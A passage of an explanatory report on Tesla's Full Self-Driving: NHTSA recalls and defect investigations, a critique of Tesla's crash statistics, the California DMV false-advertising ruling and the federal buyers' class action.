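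- stopping too briefly at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was around
- adjusting speed poorly where the limit changed, partly because of an offset that drivers could set themselves
- going straight on from certain turn-only lanes

NHTSA raised these behaviors with Tesla on January 25, 2023, and asked it to file a recall. The agency was already conducting an engineering analysis of Autopilot. After repeated meetings, Tesla agreed on February 7 to what it called a voluntary recall, "while not concurring with the agency's analysis", and it filed the report on February 15. Krisher (2023), in *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*, wrote that regulators had pressured the company into it. Tesla's disagreement did not change its duties, and its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, contains the standard legal statement that Tesla "has decided" that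 a safety defect exists.

Tesla counted 18 warranty claims that might be related, about one for every 20,000 cars, and knew of no injuries or deaths. Warranty claims are a poor measure of bad driving, though, since few people would file one because their car sped through a yellow light. The earliest claim dates from May 2019, well before the first owners received FSD Beta, so at least that one probably concerned older software.

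The remedy was a free software update that would "improve" how the car behaved in the four situations. In its report, Tesla specified no test that the new version had to pass, such as a minimum time at a stop sign. Version 12 replaced most of the old code a year later, so its network had to learn any corrections again from video.

An earlier recall, in February 2022, removed a setting designed to let FSD Beta roll slowly through some all-way stops. The December 2023 recall, of about 2 million cars, concerned whether Autopilot did enough to keep drivers attentive. Some of Tesla's biggest recalls have nothing to do with automated driving. One in August 2026 covered nearly 3 million cars with doors that may be hard to open after a crash (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla recalls nearly 3M vehicles over doors*).

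### When the cameras cannot see

On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, of how FSD performs in poor visibility. It covered an estimated 2,410,002 cars and initially included four crashes. On March 18, 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, EA26002, covering 3,203,754 cars. Much of the increase came from adding 2025 and 2026 models. By then the investigation included nine crashes, which had killed one person and injured another, and NHTSA was examining six more incidents.

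NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes the alleged defect as a failure of degradation detection, the part of FSD that should detect when camera visibility is poor and warn the driver. The warning is important because FSD has no radar to fall back on.

The failure begins when low sun, fog or airborne dust spoils the camera images. NHTSA excludes conditions the car can clear itself, such as ordinary rain that the wipers remove. The system meant to detect degraded images misses the problem or recognizes it very late, and FSD keeps driving. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, any alert came immediately before impact, so a driver who needs a second and a half to react could do little. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

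A driver who is watching the road can see fog, as Tesla can fairly point out, but cannot tell how much fog the cameras can tolerate, and may have driven through similar weather many times without trouble. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes did not know that conditions had exceeded FSD's abilities or that they needed to act.

One of the two improvements Tesla has described is an update to degradation detection. Tesla started developing it on June 28, 2024, the day after reporting a fatal crash that had happened on November 28, 2023. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes, though not necessarily prevented them, if the cars had had it. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

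The other improvement is "direct photon-counting". Tesla said on an April 2025 earnings call that it eliminates the loss of vision from glare. A camera's processor normally compresses the sensor's readings into a picture suited to human eyes, which can wash out detail in very bright areas. Feeding the readings more directly to the neural network keeps that detail. This is a plausible remedy for some glare, but it cannot recover light that fog or dust has scattered before it reaches the lens.

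Nine crashes are known among 3.2 million cars, but the true number is unknown. One reason is that Tesla, by its own account to NHTSA, could not identify relevant crashes consistently because of limits in its data and labeling. The agency thinks this may have led to under-reporting. No one outside Tesla knows how many miles FSD has driven in glare, fog or dust, so outsiders can't calculate a crash rate for those conditions.

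*Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), which NHTSA sent to Tesla on July 2, 2026, contains 24 numbered requests. One concerns a document titled "Radar Saves Us" that Tesla had handed over during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA called it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system, and demanded the related emails, meeting notes, test records and an explanation of any link to design changes. The document is not public. Its title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a safety benefit in radar, but the document could equally be a study of a few crashes, a proposal that managers rejected for good reasons, or something else.

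The agency also asked why Tesla had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. The change may be defensible, because a detector sensitive enough to catch every dangerous patch of glare will also go off in many harmless ones, and drivers learn to ignore an alarm that is usually wrong. Tesla therefore has to balance missed dangers against false alarms. NHTSA requested counts of both, along with any studies behind the change.

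Another request lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Such statements are relevant to whether FSD is defective because they affect what drivers can be expected to do in bad weather.

Tesla's answers were due on August 12, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for eight of the requests, including the one about "Radar Saves Us". A company that fails to answer fully risks fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million. If this analysis takes the usual 18 months, it will end around September 2027.

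### Red lights and wrong lanes

On October 7, 2025, NHTSA opened a separate preliminary evaluation, PE25012, of cars that broke traffic laws with FSD on. It covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths, in *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025).

Many of the reports concern red lights. In six crashes, a Tesla entered an intersection against a red light and collided with other vehicles, and four of those crashes injured people. In at least some of the incidents, the car appears to have stopped properly, then started again while the light was still red. Other reports describe cars that moved into oncoming lanes, began turning onto a road in the wrong direction, or went straight from a turn-only lane. Tesla had told NHTSA in 2023 that it would improve FSD's handling of turn-only lanes,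 so either the repair was incomplete or the problem returned with the newer software.

Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. They are stronger evidence against the software than the same number of incidents spread around the country would be, because different drivers are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same place by chance. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since dealt with the problem there, but a local fix does not show whether FSD would make the same mistake at a similar intersection elsewhere.

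NHTSA accepts that the driver is fully responsible for obeying traffic laws, but it is investigating whether some of FSD's maneuvers "forestall the driver's supervision" by coming without warning. The answer may depend on the maneuver. A driver whose stationary car creeps forward at a red light has a fair chance of braking in time. If a car swerves toward an oncoming one and both are traveling at 45 miles an hour, the gap between them shrinks by 132 feet a second, or about 200 feet before a typical driver reacts.

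By December 2025 the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) told Tesla to assess, for every crash, whether an attentive driver could have intervened, and to supply a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Tesla asked for more time, saying that a keyword search had left 8,313 records that staff had to read by hand, at about 300 a day, and that answering three large requests close together was "unduly burdensome" (NHTSA, 2026). NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026) set April 17, 2026 as the deadline for the last answers. The investigation remains a preliminary evaluation, a stage earlier than the visibility investigation.

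Tesla also updated its software the week the investigation became public, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). NHTSA is examining such updates as part of the case and has asked Tesla to give its legal or technical reasons if it does not intend to file recalls for them.

### The Katy crash and the school-zone petition

On June 19, 2026, a Model 3 drove at high speed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing 76-year-old Martha Avila. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving assistance system was on. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy replied that the driver had overridden "self-driving" by pressing the accelerator all the way down, reaching 73 miles an hour, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). Musk added that FSD drives slowly through residential streets.

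Together, these remarks imply that the system was FSD, not Autopilot, although no investigator has published a finding. The driver and Elluswamy may both be right, because pressing the accelerator in a Tesla overrides the system's speed control without necessarily switching off its steering. FSD could therefore have been on while the driver controlled the speed. If Elluswamy is right, FSD did not choose the speed that made the crash so deadly, and a defect claim would have to rest on something else, such as how the car responds when a driver presses the wrong pedal.

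NHTSA opened a special crash investigation three days later. The agency uses these investigations to study single crashes in depth, and opening one does not mean it suspects a defect across a whole model. It has opened 46 involving Teslas with driver assistance over the past decade, according to ABC News' *Top auto regulator opens special probe* (2026).

The school-zone case concerns Tesla's Robotaxis, not customers' cars. On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that the driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones, with links to three videos. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency has 120 days to grant or deny a petition, and Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026) puts the deadline around January 21,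 2027. The agency had not decided whether to open a full investigation when Claims Journal published *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) in October.

The evidence is thin, but Tesla could not answer it by citing a driver's duty to supervise. If a taxi with nobody at the wheel speeds past a school, the fault lies with Tesla's software or the people who operate it.

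NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) describes the agency's inquiry into the Cybercab's certification, which concerns whether the car meets federal equipment standards. A car can meet every standard and still have a defect, or violate a standard without failing on the road.

### Tesla's safety statistics

Tesla's broader reply to its critics is that FSD prevents far more crashes than it causes. In November 2025 it reported about 5 million miles between major collisions for cars using FSD, roughly seven times its figure of about 700,000 for the average US driver. Tesla's chief financial officer went further, saying that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, according to a letter that Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal sent to NHTSA (Senator Markey's office, 2026).

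The most serious weakness of this comparison is that the two groups differ in much more than who is driving. The average American car is older than the average Tesla and often lacks features such as automatic emergency braking. Tesla owners differ from other drivers in ways such as income. Drivers choose when to use FSD and may switch it off in the situations they find hardest.

FSD can look much safer than it is if it is used more on highways than other driving is. Suppose that cars have 0.5 crashes per million miles on highways and 2 per million on city streets, whether or not they use FSD. If 90 percent of FSD miles but only 30 percent of other miles are on highways, FSD will average 0.65 crashes per million miles and other driving 1.55. FSD will look 2.4 times as safe although it makes no difference on either kind of road.

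Tesla also compared crashes that set off an airbag in its own cars with a national average based on crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder ones. Landes, in *Tesla Allegedly Showed Misleading Data to Get Full Self-Driving Approved*, says, based on work by Reuters, that this inflated Tesla's safety advantage roughly threefold. Correcting for that alone would reduce "seven times safer" to a little over two times, before accounting for differences in cars, drivers or roads.

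The two senators also object that Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before, while NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds. If FSD creates a hazard and the driver takes over ten seconds before the crash, Tesla leaves it out of FSD's total. But the 30-second window includes some crashes that the driver caused after taking over. Comparing results under both windows would show how much the choice affects the crash count.

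According to Carrier Management (2026), 10 of the 11 traffic-safety researchers who reviewed Tesla's method for Reuters called it misleading marketing. Tesla had also shown its figures to Swedish and Dutch regulators while seeking approval for FSD in Europe, Reuters reported in *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). The Dutch authority approved FSD in April 2026 without publishing an independent analysis of crash rates.

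These objections don't prove that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. A driver and FSD together may well crash less often than a driver alone, since each can catch some of the other's mistakes. A fair test would compare the same models on the same kinds of road, in similar weather, with FSD on and off. The federal crash reports don't allow that comparison, because companies do not have to include how far their cars have driven. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage since July 2024, broken down by model and by whether FSD, Autopilot or the driver was in control.

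## Misleading advertising: the California DMV case and the buyers' lawsuit

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses the companies that make and sell cars in the state, ruled in December 2025 that Tesla had advertised both Autopilot and FSD misleadingly. Tesla has asked a court to set that ruling aside. Some people who bought FSD are suing Tesla in federal court, arguing that the company sold them cars without the hardware for self-driving. No judge or jury has yet decided that claim.

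### When a statement is misleading

A car dealer who tells a customer that a used car has new brakes is lying if the dealer knows they are old. If the dealer believes they are new, it isn't a lie, but the customer still ends up with a false belief. A dealer who promises to fit new brakes by Friday and forgets has broken a promise, and one who predicts that the brakes will last five years when they last two has made a bad forecast.

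Under California's advertising laws, a statement is misleading if it is likely to deceive a significant share of reasonable consumers, meaning ordinary buyers who are neither experts nor unusually careless. It can be misleading even if it is literally true and the advertiser did not intend to deceive anyone.

Fine print does not always excuse a misleading advertisement. In 2008 a federal appeals court considered a Gerber toddler snack whose packet showed oranges, cherries and other fruit, although the only juice in it came from white grapes. The court held that parents did not have to read the ingredients on the side of the packet to correct a false impression from the front. In 2023, in a case about shampoo, the same court held that the back of a packet can clarify the front if the front is merely ambiguous.

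Tesla sold FSD for years as "Full Self-Driving Capability". A notice on its website stated that the features available at the time needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. Some buyers would take the name to mean that the car could already drive itself. The notice contradicted that belief, but the Gerber ruling suggests that Tesla could not count on buyers to look for it. Other buyers would take "capability" to mean that the car had all the necessary equipment and would drive itself once Tesla finished the software. The notice did not correct them, because it covered only the features available at the time.

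Tesla told the DMV's judge that "capability" was a statement about the future. That argument created a problem for Tesla in the federal case, where the buyers say they believed such a statement and it was false.

### The DMV's argument

The case began with California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which concerned what Tesla's website displayed on five dates between May 2021 and July 2022. The argument ran as follows:

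1. Tesla used the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and wrote that the system was designed to make short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".
2. Customers would take these words as a claim that the car operates as an autonomous vehicle, and not simply as product names.
3. Cars with these features could not operate that way when the advertisements appeared, and they still cannot.
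4. The notice about supervision contradicted the other claims and therefore did not cure them.

The DMV and Tesla disagreed over what customers would understand from the advertising. Tesla could hardly dispute that the cars were not autonomous, since its own notice said so. The later driverless Robotaxis do not change this, because the DMV's case was about the cars and features that Tesla advertised to customers.

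The DMV also cited Tesla's description of a whole journey. The owner would get in and name a destination, or say nothing and let the car check the owner's calendar. On arrival, the owner would get out at the entrance and the car would go and park itself. Tesla wrote most of this in the future tense, which makes it easier to defend as a description of a future product, but the sentence about trips with no action required was in the present tense.

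Judge Juliet Cox of California's Office of Administrative Hearings, which hears disputes between state agencies and the businesses they license, agreed with the DMV. She wrote that a reasonable consumer would probably believe that a car with Full Self-Driving Capability could travel safely without a driver's constant attention. She called this belief wrong "both as a technological matter and as a legal matter", as quoted by the Daily Dot. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that she considered surveys of people who had seen Tesla's marketing, and that she found the name "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

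Cox was less severe about "Autopilot". Tesla had long compared the name to an aircraft's autopilot, which does much of the flying but still needs a pilot. She accepted that the word was not unambiguously false, but thought Tesla was using its ambiguity to mislead people while keeping some deniability. This half of her decision may be the more vulnerable, because if a name is only ambiguous, Tesla can cite the shampoo ruling and argue that its notices made the meaning clear.

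### Tesla's replies

Tesla argued that no reasonable person would take "Full Self-Driving" to mean that its cars needed no supervision. At a hearing in June 2024, its lawyers said that later software updates would give the cars the advertised capabilities, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). The company has also called the term "self-driving" "aspirational", according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*. Cox refused to dismiss the case before the DMV had presented its evidence. In her final decision, she rejected the argument about future updates because Tesla had written its advertising in the present tense.

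Tesla's lawyer also told her that the company had "clearly and consistently" explained that drivers must supervise, according to Insurance Journal's *California Regulator Puts Tesla Sales Suspension Order on Hold* (2025). This is good reason to think that many buyers knew they had to supervise by the time they paid, and nearly all of them must have learned it on their first drive. But an advertisement can persuade someone to buy before they see a warning, and a driver who has read one may still trust the system too much because of its name.

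After the ruling, Tesla complained that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Cox had already written that the DMV can regulate car advertising without evidence that a particular advertisement deceived or harmed anyone, because it may act to prevent deception, according to TechCrunch's *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*. This is a sensible rule for a safety regulator, since some drivers would discover their mistake only in a crash.

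Tesla's complaint about delay has more substance. The company argued that the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016 but had done nothing for years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023). The Center for Auto Safety's *CWD and CAS Tesla Autopilot Letter to DMV 2019* (2019) supports the factual part of this claim. It shows that two consumer groups asked the DMV in May 2018, and again in 2019, to investigate the marketing of Autopilot. Still, courts seldom treat a regulator's slowness as permission, particularly when the rule protects the public, and the argument did not stop the case.

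Tesla also said that the DMV was violating its right to free speech. The US Supreme Court has held since 1980 that the First Amendment protects advertising only if it is not misleading, so this defense can work for FSD only if Tesla first shows that Cox was wrong about the name. The defense may be stronger for "Autopilot". When an advertisement is only potentially misleading, the Constitution may require a state to order a clearer disclaimer instead of banning the words.

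### From the accusations to Tesla's lawsuit

The California DMV served its original accusation on Tesla on July 28, 2022. News reports usually date the accusations to that month, but the DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) dates them to November 2023. Transport Topics' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot* describes the later filing as an amended complaint. The case covered two licenses, one to make cars and one to sell them.

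Cox held a five-day hearing in July 2025 and issued a proposed decision on November 20, recommending that the DMV suspend both licenses for 30 days. Tesla called this "draconian". Cox replied that Tesla had given the DMV no reason to expect it to change the Autopilot name without the threat of suspension. She did not order Tesla to repay customers, because the case had not established how much money anyone had lost.

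The judge's decision became public on December 16, as Mui and Nieves reported in *California DMV gives Tesla more time after judge calls for suspending sales* (2025). That day the DMV adopted her findings but reduced the penalties. It permanently shelved the suspension of Tesla's manufacturing license, which would have stopped production at a Fremont factory that builds about half a million cars a year. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its right to sell cars in California for 30 days. It set no such deadline for FSD because Tesla had already renamed it FSD (Supervised).

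To avoid the suspension, Tesla had to confirm either that it had stopped using the Autopilot name or that its cars could operate without active human monitoring, according to EVMagz. Tesla gave up the name, and on February 17 the California DMV announced in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that it would not suspend either license.

Tesla also ended the Autopilot package in the US and Canada and replaced the $8,000 one-time purchase of FSD with a $99 monthly subscription, according to Particle.news' *Tesla Sues California DMV to Overturn 'False Advertiser' Ruling*. The DMV had not asked for the subscription, and Tesla had another reason to want it, since subscriptions count toward Musk's pay award. The switch still changes the risk to customers, who had been paying $8,000 partly for features that did not yet exist. A subscriber would take almost seven years to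 spend that much and can cancel if the features never come.

On February 13, four days before the DMV announced that Tesla had complied, the company sued to overturn the ruling. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling* asks why Tesla would fight a decision it had already obeyed. One likely reason is the appeal deadline, which EVMagz gives as February 14. Missing it would probably have left Tesla with a final ruling that people suing the company could cite. Complying protected Tesla's sales in the meantime.

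Tesla filed the suit in Los Angeles County Superior Court (case no. 26STCP00629), alleging that the DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labeled it a false advertiser (Konnath, *Tesla Says Calif. DMV 'Baselessly' Called It A False Advertiser*, 2026). The company argues that the order is factually wrong and unconstitutional, and says it tells customers several times during a purchase that neither Autopilot nor Full Self-Driving makes a car fully autonomous (VCPost, *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Autopilot, Full Self-Driving Marketing Restrictions*, 2026). The DMV has said that it will defend Cox's decision. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Courts normally review an agency's decision on the record of the original hearing, without a new trial.

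### The buyers' case

The federal case, *In re Tesla Advanced Driver Assistance Systems Litigation*, combines lawsuits that five Tesla customers filed in September 2022. Thomas LoSavio now represents the buyers. The court has narrowed the case by sending one group of plaintiffs to private arbitration and dismissing every claim based on a warranty. It also dismissed a claim about the 2016 demonstration film, reasoning that the car in the film was driving itself, even if it drove badly, and that the film gave no date for full autonomy.

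The buyers' main surviving allegation is that Tesla falsely claimed in October 2016 that its new cars already had the hardware for full self-driving. They have considerable evidence that this was false for older cars, including Musk's admission about the third-generation computer. It is less clear whether it was false for newer cars, because Robotaxis with similar cameras do drive themselves, though not at the Level 5 that Musk specified in 2016.

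A refund of a few thousand dollars is rarely worth a federal lawsuit, so the buyers asked for class certification, which lets many people sue together. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted it on August 18, 2025, in the *Redacted Order Certifying Classes and Appointing Counsel* (2025). Two classes, both made up of Californians who paid separately for FSD, could seek money. Members of the first paid between October 20, 2016 and May 19, 2017. Members of the second paid from then until July 31, 2024 and had opted out of Tesla's arbitration agreement. Lin ended the second period in July 2024 because Tesla removed the hardware statement from its website that August. A third class could ask the court to stop Tesla from repeating the statement. It consisted of members of the first two who would like to buy FSD again but feel unable to trust Tesla's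 advertising.

To certify the classes, Lin had to find that the buyers' claims depended mostly on questions with the same answer for everyone. She thought one such question was whether the hardware was good enough. Tesla objected that its cars had different computers and cameras, but the buyers' expert said that the sensors in all of them performed poorly in bad weather. Lin also rejected Tesla's argument about its disclaimers, because a customer could believe both that self-driving was awaiting regulatory approval and that the car had the right hardware.

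The hardest question was whether the buyers had all seen the hardware statement. By Tesla's figures, about 11 million people visited its website in December 2019, but only about 14,000 opened the Autopilot page, where the statement appeared. Lin answered that most visitors were not there to buy FSD. Tesla runs no conventional advertising campaigns and has no independent dealers, and the Autopilot page was its main written description of FSD. She inferred that almost everyone spending thousands of dollars on FSD would have read the page.

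The visitor figures are consistent with either side's account, because customers could order FSD without opening the page. If 5,000 people bought FSD in a month when 14,000 opened the page, for example, the visitors could have included all of the buyers or very few of them. Lin's inference is reasonable for a typical buyer but weaker for someone who bought FSD after a friend's recommendation or a test drive.

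Lin refused to make the same inference about Musk's forecast of a drive from Los Angeles to New York. The evidence showed that he had made the forecast only four times, and never on Tesla's website. One of his posts about it drew around 300 responses.

On October 16, 2026, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals threw out the certification of all three classes. The three judges held that there were too many individual questions about what each buyer saw before paying, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers' lawyers responded that the judges had not fully appreciated how important the hardware statement was to Tesla's marketing. A losing side normally has 14 days to ask the same judges, or a larger panel of the court, to rehear an appeal.

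The Ninth Circuit did not decide whether the hardware statement was true, or whether it would mislead a reasonable consumer. LoSavio's case continues. The decision could still keep most other buyers from getting a refund, since few will sue alone. Some owners, though, have won small claims against Tesla in the US and Britain. The ruling is also a problem for a related lawsuit filed on June 4, 2026, whose *Class Action Complaint* (2026) makes similar allegations about Tesla's hardware. The buyers in that case will need better evidence of who saw the statement, such as purchase records matched to visits to the page.

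The DMV won and the buyers lost their classes partly because they had to prove different things:

| | DMV | Buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Main statements | The two product names and the sentence about trips | The hardware statement |
| Effect on customers | Likely to mislead a reasonable consumer | The same, for the claims under consumer law |
| Who saw the statement | No need to show that any particular person did | Almost every member of the class, if they are to sue together |
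| Tesla's state of mind | Irrelevant | For fraud, that Tesla knew the statement was false or made it recklessly |
| Financial loss | None needed for a suspension | The difference between the price and the value of what they received |
| Possible result | Suspension of Tesla's licenses | Refunds, and an order to stop making the claim |

A final victory for the DMV would help the buyers only a little, because Cox's findings concern the product names and Tesla's description of what the system could do, and do not settle whether the cars had adequate hardware.

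### New names in Europe

Tesla has also dropped the term "self-driving" in Europe to appease regulators, Claims Journal reported on October 9, 2026. Tesla gave up "Autopilot" in California while denying wrongdoing, and the European change is likewise not an admission that the old name misled anyone. But it does support Cox's view that clearer names would not be much of a burden, since Tesla can evidently sell the software without calling it self-driving.

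In August 2025, a Florida jury awarded $243 million against Tesla in a different kind of case. The jury had to decide how far the company was responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot, not whether its advertising had misled FSD buyers.
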